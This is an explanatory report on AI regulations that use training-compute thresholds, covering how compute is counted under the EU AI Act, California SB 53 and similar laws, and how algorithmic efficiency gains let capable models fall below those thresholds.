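# AI rules tied to outdated technical triggers: compute thresholds, chatbot definitions and slow revision

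## Training compute as a legal trigger: why it was chosen, how it is counted and where it applies

Many laws on artificial intelligence (AI) impose duties on a model, system or company only when a technical condition, called a trigger, is met. The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models mainly on those whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's threshold is 10^26. Other statutes apply only if a product counts as a chatbot. Legislators use the number of operations as a technical proxy, a quantity that stands in for something harder to measure, usually a model's capacity to help somebody do serious damage.

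A proxy can become a less accurate measure of what it represents while the statute that uses it stays unchanged. How badly this damages a law depends on how its trigger works. Most laws on advanced models use a training compute threshold as a trigger.

Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, its parameters, until the model's outputs improve. These adjustments require arithmetic, and each step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of these operations, whereas the FLOP per second that chipmakers advertise is a measure of speed. An Nvidia A100 chip running at its peak of 312 trillion operations a second performs about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. About 53,000 of these chips running continuously at that speed would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in a week.

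### From a feared harm to a legal duty

Drafters who set a threshold like 10^25 start from a harm they fear, say a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital network. They ask what a model would have to be able to do to make that harm likelier, such as finding flaws in software and writing code that exploits them. Nobody can test a model for this ability before it exists, and testing afterwards takes time and the results can be disputed. So the drafters choose a countable measure that tends to rise with ability, in this case training compute, and attach duties to every model above a set value. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a defence of the method from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, set out the same steps as five questions, about risks, models, metrics, thresholds and requirements. The answer to one question limits the answers to others. Strict requirements,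 for instance, call for a higher threshold that catches fewer models.

A rule becomes less accurate each time it substitutes something easier to measure for what it is meant to control. Suppose a town council wants quiet nights but has no staff to measure noise, so it bans garden gatherings of more than twenty people after ten o'clock. The ban is over-inclusive because it catches a quiet reading group of twenty-five, which the council never meant to restrict, and under-inclusive because it misses three teenagers with a large loudspeaker, whom the council did mean to restrict. Lowering the limit to ten people would catch more quiet dinners and still miss the teenagers. If powerful loudspeakers become cheap, the rule will work less well even if its wording stays the same.

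Training compute thresholds cover some models that pose little danger, as Heim and Koessler concede, and miss some that took little compute to train but could pose considerable danger. They defend the thresholds on the grounds that every other available measure is worse for the law's particular purpose.

### The case for counting operations

The argument rests on a statistical link between computation and capability. Researchers who train language models at different scales find that a model's loss, its error in predicting text, falls in a regular way as training compute rises, a pattern known as scaling laws. Models with lower loss tend to perform better on useful tasks. A more capable model is then more dangerous, both because an attacker can do more with it and because more people come to rely on it, so its failures do more harm.

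Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) take much the same view in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service. They reproduce a plot of 231 language models in which larger training runs reach lower loss. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because Lennart Heim is an author of both works and the JRC includes a disclaimer that the study does not state the Commission's position. The study is also more cautious about whether lower loss means greater capability. Once post-training (fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the main run) is taken into account, compute correlates only weakly with performance averaged over many tasks and does not reliably predict performance on any single task. This is awkward for legislators because the harms that prompted the law usually depend on one or two particular abilities,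 such as hacking or help with biological weapons, which average performance does not predict.

The remaining, practical arguments are stronger. A company can estimate training compute before training because it has to reserve the chips and budget in advance. Heim and Koessler rightly emphasize this. A regulator who wants the developer to guard a model against theft during training needs a trigger that works before training starts, so it can't rely on capability tests, which require a finished model, or user counts, which require a released one.

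Training compute also rises with the cost of developing a model. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at 2024 rental prices, the final training run costs roughly $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, excluding staff and earlier experiments. A threshold at either level therefore spares university groups and most start-ups without a separate exemption. This protection weakens as computation gets cheaper, and they cite an estimate that the number of operations per dollar on machine-learning chips doubles about every 2.1 years.

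A limit on training compute also seems harder to evade than a limit on benchmark scores. A developer could perhaps lower a model's score without changing much about the model, but staying under a compute limit means training with less compute, which at any given state of the art produces a weaker model. Better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability, and Heim and Koessler treat this as ordinary progress, not evasion. That distinction matters for judging the developer's motives, but the model escapes the regulator's notice in either case.

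The last claim is that outsiders can check the figure. Cloud companies know how many chips a customer used and for how long, and they can confirm this without seeing the customer's data or model design. But most of the systems needed for such checks do not exist. Erben and colleagues say that the legal authority to demand these records under the AI Act is unclear, and that comprehensive verification would probably need new legal frameworks or international agreements. Among other measures, they suggest requiring cloud companies to identify large customers, creating a register of big computing clusters, and protecting whistleblowers. For now, regulators mostly rely on what developers report.

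Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, because compute correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. Risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well hospitals or power companies can withstand an attack. They conclude that the threshold should serve only as an initial filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. Developers of those models should have to notify the government, run evaluations and assess risks, and the results should determine which safeguards they need. Precautions can apply in the meantime, provided the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary.

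Other fields use crude numerical filters like this to decide what to inspect more closely, without much controversy. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and only then studies the site. The EU's Digital Services Act imposes extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union.

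Heim and Koessler respond most directly to Sara Hooker, who argued in 2024 that compute is a poor proxy for risk and that thresholds based on it may soon be obsolete. They accept much of her first point but think compute still works as an initial filter. On the second, they expect any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual. Much depends on this forecast, because closer review can clear harmless models that the filter catches, but a dangerous model below the threshold never gets that review.

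### Two ways of counting

A threshold needs a count, and there are two common ways to get one. The hardware-based method works from the machines:

C = number of chips × time in use × peak speed × utilisation

Here C is training compute in FLOP, time is in seconds and peak speed is in FLOP per second. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another, and language-model training typically reaches 20% to 60% of peak speed, according to the JRC study.

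Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters released in 2024, on a cluster of 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip can perform close to 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit number format that is standard for training. At 40% utilisation, the cluster performs about 6.6 × 10^18 useful operations a second. It would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations on the eighteenth day and reach 10^26 after nearly six months.

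The other method works from the design of the model, and for most language models it reduces to a short formula:

C = 6 × N × D

N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the word fragments into which developers split text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The word "active" matters for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network. If such a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion for each token, N is 50 billion.

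For Llama 3.1 405B, with about 15.6 trillion training tokens, the sum is

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The formula leaves out some of the work a language model does to relate each token in a passage to the others. This work grows with the length of the passage. Most of Llama's training texts were about 8,000 tokens long, but about 5% of the training used texts of 131,000 tokens. Erben and colleagues report that a detailed count that includes this work comes to 4.06 × 10^25 operations, which differs from the formula's result by about 6%. They recommend the short formula for most purposes.

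Because the formula multiplies model size by the amount of training data, a small model can have a higher compute count than a larger one. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives two examples. A model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A model with 600 million parameters, less than a sixth of that size, comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

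The hardware-based method and the formula do not always agree closely. Across the 23 models for which the JRC study could compare them, the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4. The study leans towards the hardware-based method for regulators because it is simple, works with any training technique and reveals fewer trade secrets than the formula, which requires the model's size and the volume of its training data. However, chip logs show how much computation the chips did but not its purpose, so they cannot separate out any kinds of computation that the law excludes. The study therefore recommends that developers report both estimates, so that a large discrepancy prompts questions.

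The Commission asks for less. A developer may use any method, as long as it judges the estimate to be accurate to within 30% and documents its assumptions. So a developer could in good faith report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model whose true total is 1.04 × 10^25, just over the 10^25 threshold. How much this matters depends on how many models are near the threshold. Erben and colleagues are not very concerned about errors of this size, since thresholds move in factors of ten. That is fair for the system as a whole, but a company with an estimate of 9.5 × 10^24 still has to decide whether to notify.

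### What goes into the total

Deciding which computation to count in C is harder than applying the formulas, and experts and lawmakers disagree about it.

Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the main run on general data, for three reasons. First, the scaling laws that justify the threshold describe pre-training. Second, fine-tuning used little compute by comparison, usually around 1% of the pre-training total and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of. Third, developers, often at other companies, fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so recounting each time would be burdensome for everyone. The second reason has weakened fastest, since a year later the JRC study estimated that post-training made up about 20% of the compute used for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model.

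Lawmakers in the EU and California count computation beyond the initial training run. Recital 111 of the AI Act, part of the explanatory preamble, refers to the "cumulative" computation used before deployment, including pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. California's statute counts the original run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications.

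The European Commission has had to set rules for what counts as "cumulative" compute. In general, developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer uses another model to generate training examples and keeps them private, the compute used to generate them counts, even for examples the developer discards. A developer who generates 100 examples and trains on the best 10 therefore counts the compute for all 100. If a developer merges in weights from other models, the compute used to train those weights also counts. All operations count equally, regardless of numerical precision.

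The exclusions are just as important. Developers may leave out:

- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because nobody can reliably tell it from other public text;
- evaluations and red-teaming, meaning tests in which people try to make the model misbehave;
- exploratory research and failed experiments, where only the human researchers learnt anything;
- the training of a parent model used in distillation, that is, the stronger model whose outputs teach the new one;
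- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning.

Most of these exclusions have a sensible administrative reason. The distillation exclusion deserves the most attention, because the new model gains ability from computation that isn't counted in its own total. Erben and colleagues warn more generally that any definition of cumulative compute gives developers a reason to design around it, and they expect the term to need frequent reassessment. They would have left private synthetic data out of the count by default, because it resembles human-written data and can be used in many training runs, but they acknowledge that the recital suggests including it.

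### The thresholds in law

Article 51 of the AI Act classifies a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. Article 51(2) presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission expects developers to estimate the compute before the main training run begins, and the notification must give the figure to two significant digits. From then on, the developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

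This is a presumption, and a developer can contest it by showing that its model is not among the most advanced. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. Good safeguards count only as part of compliance, not as grounds for exclusion. So far this resembles the filter that Heim and Koessler recommend, and they judged the Act largely consistent with their advice.

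The European Commission says that "high-impact capabilities" does not refer to a fixed level, since the most advanced models keep changing, but the threshold is fixed at 10^25 operations. That figure probably reflected the best models available when negotiators settled the text, as the JRC study suggests. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, says the law regulates general-purpose models "according to their capabilities". That is the aim, but the trigger is a count of operations. The Commission has the power to amend the figure. It had not committed to doing so by April 2026, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). None of the changes that Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists from that year's amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, affects the figure.

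The systemic-risk class is part of a wider class, general-purpose AI models, whose developers must produce technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of training data. The Act defines these models as showing "significant generality" and sets no compute threshold for them. The Commission's 2025 guidelines add a threshold of more than 10^23 FLOP and require that the model can generate language or turn text into images or video. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the consultation draft had proposed 10^22. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that the smaller models behind its earlier estimate were non-commercial research projects and did not represent the models the Act was meant to cover.

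The 10^23 FLOP threshold is only indicative, and the guidelines are not binding. A model built solely to transcribe speech stays outside the class even at 10^24 FLOP, and a model below the threshold can fall inside if it turns out to be general. Allowing evidence about a model to override the threshold in either direction is a simple way to make a crude number less rigid.

The guidelines also give a provider's duties to a company that modifies someone else's model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company could use more than 10^25 FLOP, the systemic-risk threshold,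 to modify it without taking on a provider's duties. The Commission admits that few modifications may currently qualify and describes the rule as forward-looking.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

In the United States the usual figure is ten times higher. It comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Companies developing models trained with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about current and planned training, explain how they protected the model's weights (its learned parameters), and share the results of red-team tests. A separate threshold of 10^23 operations applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order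 on 20 January 2025.

The Commerce Department used the same number that month in an export rule, the AI Diffusion Framework. The rule would have required a licence to export the unpublished weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it was rescinding the framework and would not enforce it.

By then state legislators had adopted the figure. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) says the law defines a frontier model as a general, adaptable model trained on broad data with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The revoked order used the same phrase. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains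 that the law requires developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, sets up a channel for reporting critical safety incidents and protects whistleblowers. Only frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, according to BillTrack50's summary of the bill. Smaller developers of frontier models must still publish a transparency report.

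California's legislators knew that this leaves gaps. They wrote in the act's findings (reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025*) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a test of computing costs above $100 million. Later amendments brought it close to California's law and replaced the cost test with one for revenue above $500 million. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the compute threshold to a decree, which also sets it at 10^26 operations and adds conditions about how advanced the technology is and how serious its effects could be.

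| Instrument | Number | Status in late 2026 | What else must be true | What the trigger sets off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | More than 10^25 FLOP | In force; fines possible since 2 August 2026 | General-purpose model; developer has not rebutted the presumption | Notification, evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| Commission guidelines, general-purpose line | More than 10^23 FLOP (indicative) | Current; not binding | Generates language, or images or video from text; genuinely general | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data |
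| Commission guidelines, modified models | More than one third of the original model's compute (indicative) | Current; not binding | Modifier is a different company from the original provider | Provider's duties for the modification; systemic-risk duties if the original model carried them |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations; 10^23 for mainly biological data | Revoked 20 January 2025 | None for the general line | Reports on training, security of weights and red-team results |
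| US AI Diffusion Framework | More than 10^26 operations | Rescission announced 13 May 2025; not enforced | Closed model weights | Export licence |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | In force since 1 January 2026 | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Transparency reports and incident reports; published safety framework for large developers |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 operations | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Revenue above $500 million for the main duties | Published safety framework, incident reports |
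| South Korea AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 FLOP, set by decree | In force since 22 January 2026 | Advanced technology; potentially serious effects on life, safety or basic rights | Risk assessment and mitigation over the system's life |

Whether Llama 3.1 405B is covered depends on the threshold. Its training compute of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP is almost four times the European threshold, but it would need about 2.6 times as much to count as a frontier model in California. Because Meta released the model before August 2025, it has until August 2027 to bring it into compliance with the European rules.

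## How algorithmic progress lowers the compute a capability needs

Over time, developers can build more capable models with the number of operations used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Researchers find better network designs, choose their training data more carefully and learn how to divide a compute budget between a bigger model and more text, so a later team reaches the same capability with less compute. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields.

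A compute threshold is like a law that identifies long car journeys by how much petrol they burn. As engines improve, drivers can go further without reaching the limit.

### How fast a fixed threshold decays

Suppose efficiency grows by a factor g every year. A capability that needs C₀ operations today needs C₀/g in a year's time and C₀/g² the year after, so after t years it needs

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

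To find how long a capability takes to fall from California's threshold to the EU's, set C₀ to 10^26 and C(t) to 10^25. Then g^t must equal 10, and taking logarithms gives

t = ln 10 / ln g

Algorithmic progress also lets a developer who stays just under 10^25 operations train a more capable model each year. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference year. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after three years a run just under a fixed threshold of 10^25 can match one that would have needed nearly 10^25 × g³ operations with the old methods.

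| Efficiency gain per year (g) | Compute needed halves every | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 | What a 10^26 capability needs after three years | Effective compute allowed under a 10^25 line after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 7.6 months | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^26 |
| 6× | 4.6 months | 1.3 years | 4.6 × 10^23 | 2.2 × 10^27 |
| 16× | 3 months | 0.8 years | 2.4 × 10^22 | 4.1 × 10^28 |
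| 60× | 2 months | 0.6 years | 4.6 × 10^20 | 2.2 × 10^30 |

Even the slowest of these rates, 3× a year, seriously weakens a fixed compute threshold within three years. President Biden's order introduced the figure of 10^26 operations in October 2023. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations then takes 3.7 × 10^24 in October 2026, which is below both the EU's threshold and California's.

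Extrapolating the highest rate for long gives implausible results. In the last row, it reduces 10^26 operations to 4.6 × 10^20 in three years. A single A100 chip at peak speed could perform that many operations in less than three weeks. The formula also makes the strong assumption that g is the same for every capability, developer and size of training run.

### How researchers measure the rate

The 3× figure was the standard one for some time. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) started from the scaling law that relates a model's loss to its number of parameters and amount of training data. They added a term that makes each parameter and each piece of data count for more each year, and fitted the result to about 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They measured performance by how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia or from the Penn Treebank,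 an older collection. They found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The compute a capability needs would then fall from 10^26 to 10^25 in 17 months at the short end of that interval, and in nearly four years at the long end.

This estimate is now largely out of date. Its data stop in the year of Biden's order, and it leaves out post-training. It also measures how well models predict text, which is a different skill from finding flaws in a hospital's software.

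Anson Ho, the 2024 paper's lead author, has since become one of its sharper critics. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review of the field for the research organisation Epoch AI, he concedes that the paper's model treated all laboratories as equally skilled at any given date, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and that true algorithmic progress might be as much as nine times slower. With updated data, the 2024 method gives a 95% interval of 1.5× to 64× a year.

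In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tried to measure capability more directly. Old models score zero on benchmarks hard enough to challenge current ones, so the researchers used 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, to place every model and every benchmark on a single scale. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it.

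They then related capability to compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The term k is how much capability increases with extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Estimating k requires models that differ in scale but use the same methods, and enough data was available for three families, Meta's LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Matching last year's capability therefore takes e^(0.297/0.168) times less compute this year, or about 6 times less.

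Most of the uncertainty comes from k, which is estimated from twelve models from one company, Meta. The first two model families imply gains of 5× and 4× a year. Llama 3.1 has a lower k, meaning that extra compute improved Meta's models less, so the method attributes more of the improvement to better algorithms and gives an estimate of 20× a year. Ho and colleagues can't explain the difference. They trust the Llama 3.1 result less but found no strong reason to exclude it. Including it gives a range of 1× to 50× a year, and at 1× a threshold would not decay at all.

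Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours strict limits on AI development, gives much higher estimates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of thirteen scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, he finds the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model that did so. He then fits a line through those models to estimate how fast the training compute needed for that score fell. The median rate is 16× a year, and an average with weights that Scher chose himself is 57×, which he rounds to 60×.

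The lines show very different rates. The compute needed fell about 2× a year at a score of 50 and about 30,000× a year at a score of 45. No real process behaves like that, and the gap probably arises because each line has only a handful of models on it. A commenter on Scher's post objected that the result depended on two models, Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers had made up for inefficient methods by using more compute. Scher removed both and still got 16× and 44×, and the commenter withdrew the claim.

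The commenter's other doubts are better founded. Newer models have had more chances to train on benchmark questions, deliberately or accidentally. Reasoning models also shift some compute from training to use, where this method doesn't count it. Still, the commenter's and Scher's forecasts were not far apart. The commenter expected the compute needed for one high score to fall about 13-fold in the year to September 2026, but warned that such a measure overstates real progress. Scher's overall guess was 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

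Other estimates are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites a 2025 guess of about 4× a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and an estimate of about 3× a year based on the falling prices of open models. Epoch AI's review adds a comparison that needs little statistical analysis. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, which implies a gain of 2× to 5× a year.

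These estimates are not fully independent, because Ho led two of the studies and wrote the review, and Scher took his compute figures from Epoch's database. Ho's best guess, counting post-training, is 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, and he suggests that it could easily change. A legislator could reasonably plan for a range of 3× to 20× a year. A tenfold compute gap closes in about two years at the slow end of that range and nine months at the fast end.

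### Going first and catching up

Part of the spread between 3× and 60× comes from researchers measuring two different things. One is progress at the frontier, meaning how much further the leading laboratory could get this year with last year's compute. Nobody can observe this directly, because measuring progress since 2012 would require knowing what researchers in 2012 could have built with a modern data centre. Researchers usually estimate it by training small models with the old methods and extrapolating.

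The other is how soon anyone can match a laboratory's result with much less compute than the laboratory used. Release dates, benchmark scores and compute estimates are enough to measure it, and Scher set out to measure only this.

Matching an existing capability should usually take less compute than reaching it first. The follower knows that the result is possible, and often roughly how the leader did it. Distillation also lets the follower benefit from the leader's compute without including it in its own total. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their data for this reason, which is partly why their central figure is lower than Scher's. However, if extra compute improves frontier models very little, leaders depend on better methods more than anyone. The rate of progress in catching up and the rate at the frontier are therefore related, but one can't be calculated from the other.

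When a law targets a specific ability, such as help with designing a pathogen, the rate that matters is how fast the compute needed to match that ability falls. The first developer to reach the ability may well cross the threshold, with the regulator informed, but the tenth may be far below it. Defenders of thresholds can fairly answer that the first crossing serves as a warning, and the formula shows how long the warning lasts. Suppose the first model with the ability took 10^26 operations and the threshold is 10^25. If the compute needed falls by 3× a year, a regulator has about two years before others can reach the same ability below the threshold. At 16× a year, it has ten months.

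### Whether the gains depend on scale

The rate of progress might differ greatly between rich developers and poor ones, which an average would not show. The 2024 estimate implied that language models had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To identify the inventions behind that gain, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed improvements one at a time from a small transformer, the network design behind today's language models. They then measured how much more compute it needed to do equally well.

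Most single improvements less than doubled efficiency, and their gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that a modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older design that transformers replaced, but the measured figure was 7.9 times.

The missing gains appeared when the team trained larger models. Their transformer was about 8 times as efficient as an LSTM at one level of loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower loss that took more compute to reach. Extending those curves to the training compute of a notable 2023 model, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, gives a total gain of 3,360×, or about 2.1× a year. The move to transformers and a better division of compute between model size and training data, known as Chinchilla scaling, account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 operations, the gain over the whole period might have been only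 20×.

If this is right, g is larger for larger runs, and a small group with a few chips gains less from algorithmic progress than the rates in the table suggest. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has favoured developers with the most compute, and that it could slow if training runs stopped growing.

This finding is less reassuring for legislators than it seems. A developer just under the EU's threshold might use 9 × 10^24 operations, and at that scale nearly all the benefits of size are available. The two big changes, transformers (2017) and Chinchilla scaling (2022), also came before the thresholds, so the leading models the drafters knew in 2023 could already use both. How much a threshold set in 2023 has weakened since then depends on later improvements, which the study doesn't cover.

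The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends heavily on the baseline. A series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers appears to gain 63% a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but it shows a constant 2× advantage over ordinary transformers.

The experiments were also small. The largest model had 29 million parameters, and Ho calls the extrapolation from such runs heroic. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is nearly 800 times higher than even the end of the team's extrapolated curves. Nobody has published a controlled test of algorithmic progress anywhere near that scale, probably because each run would cost several million dollars.

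Ho suspects that better data explains much of what the design changes don't. OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 came out almost six years apart, so a gain of 10× a year implies that V3 is nearly a million times more efficient, although the two networks do not look that different. In between, developers moved from raw web pages to text they had heavily filtered, or generated with other models, for the tasks they cared about. If Ho is right, the compute a capability needs would keep falling even if training runs stopped growing for a time. He notes that capabilities rose over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by gains that depend on scale.

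A government could try to slow the decay by restricting researchers' access to chips, but some algorithmic innovations take little compute to develop. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates how much compute each took to develop. Nine took almost none, because they compute the same result faster. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations on one machine with eight chips, or 1/250,000 of the EU's threshold.

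If regulators had capped every researcher at the compute used to train GPT-2, or at eight H100 chips, either cap would have ruled out only about half of the 36 innovations, despite being far harsher than anything in the AI Act or SB 53. Barnett counts only published experiments, so the total compute used, including failed attempts, was higher. The compute behind new innovations is also growing about 2.5× a year, so a cap might block more of them later. And if Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, researchers under a cap could overlook a good idea because it looks unimpressive in a small test.

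### Models below the line

Comparing individual models provides a cruder check. In Scher's data, the first model to score 25 on the Artificial Analysis index was Llama 3.1 405B, in July 2024, with nearly four times the compute of the EU's threshold. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, scored 65.9. Epoch puts its training compute at 3.8 × 10^24 operations, according to the discussion under Scher's post. That is a tenth of Llama's compute, so the model with the much higher score falls below the EU's threshold while the weaker one is above it, the reverse of what a drafter would want. However, a score on one index doesn't measure danger, and some of the newer model's advantage probably comes from reasoning at length before it answers.

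EXAONE 4.0, a model with 1.2 billion parameters in the same data, also reached a score of 25, about a year after Llama did. It is a large part of why the line for that score falls about 210× a year. Scher's critic said they had no idea how to explain the EXAONE result.

Training compute is harder to estimate for the leading open-weight models of 2026, whose weights anyone can download, because the formula C = 6 × N × D requires the number of training tokens (D) as well as the number of active parameters (N). *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* notes that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had not disclosed Kimi K3's training data when it launched the model in July 2026. The number of active parameters still gives a useful bound. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* puts it at 104.2 billion for K3 and 49 billion for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025) gives both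 figures for K3's predecessor, Kimi K2, which has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens.

| Model | Active parameters | Pre-training compute | Tokens needed to pass 10^25 | Tokens needed to pass 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 52 trillion | 520 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) | 49 billion | Depends on token count | 34 trillion | 340 trillion |
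| Kimi K3 (2026) | 104.2 billion | Depends on token count | 16 trillion | 160 trillion |

Llama 3.1 405B trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, and the small model in the European Commission's example trained on 36 trillion. If Moonshot trained K3 on as many tokens as K2, its pre-training would take 9.7 × 10^24 operations, which is 3% under the EU's threshold and within the 30% margin of error that the Commission allows. A modest amount of post-training would put it over the threshold. K3 would need ten times as many tokens as Llama, or an enormous amount of post-training, to count as a frontier model under California's threshold.

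By most accounts K3 is close to the best closed models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes it as near-frontier in both performance and price. It reached the top of WebDev Arena, a blind comparison of coding models, within hours of its launch, and on Moonshot's own coding benchmark it scored four points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Gaps in score don't convert neatly into months of delay, but these results make it plausible that a model near the frontier in July 2026 falls outside the main American statutes on frontier models because its training used too little compute.

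Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K3*, also claims that K3 turns compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, released a year earlier. The claim is unaudited, and the company has an incentive to choose a flattering comparison, yet the figure is still lower than most of the yearly estimates above. A lower figure is to be expected, because a laboratory improving on its own previous model is closer to frontier progress than to catching up. At 2.5× a year, the compute needed for a capability takes about two and a half years to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 operations.

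Training compute can also be a poor guide to the capabilities of leading closed models. Ho reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, released about a month after xAI's Grok 4, used around a fifth of the training compute for similar performance. This gap reflects a difference between the two companies and is weak evidence about the pace of progress, since a fivefold gain every month would multiply efficiency by 244 million in a year.

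Epoch concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier that year. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 in its high-effort setting scores 2.65, a gap about as large as the frontier's gain in a year. A regulator who ranked the two models by compute alone would therefore probably have placed GPT-5 below GPT-4.5, despite its higher score.

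### Hooker's objection and the reply

Sara Hooker argued against compute thresholds in 2024, before most of these figures existed. Regulators who write a number into law assume they can predict which abilities appear at which scale. She thinks the record gives them little reason to think so, since small recent models keep outperforming large older ones.

The evidence since then has mostly supported her view. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) likewise calls it problematic to assume that the EU's threshold separates high-risk systems from lower-risk ones, or that it will stay useful as the field advances.

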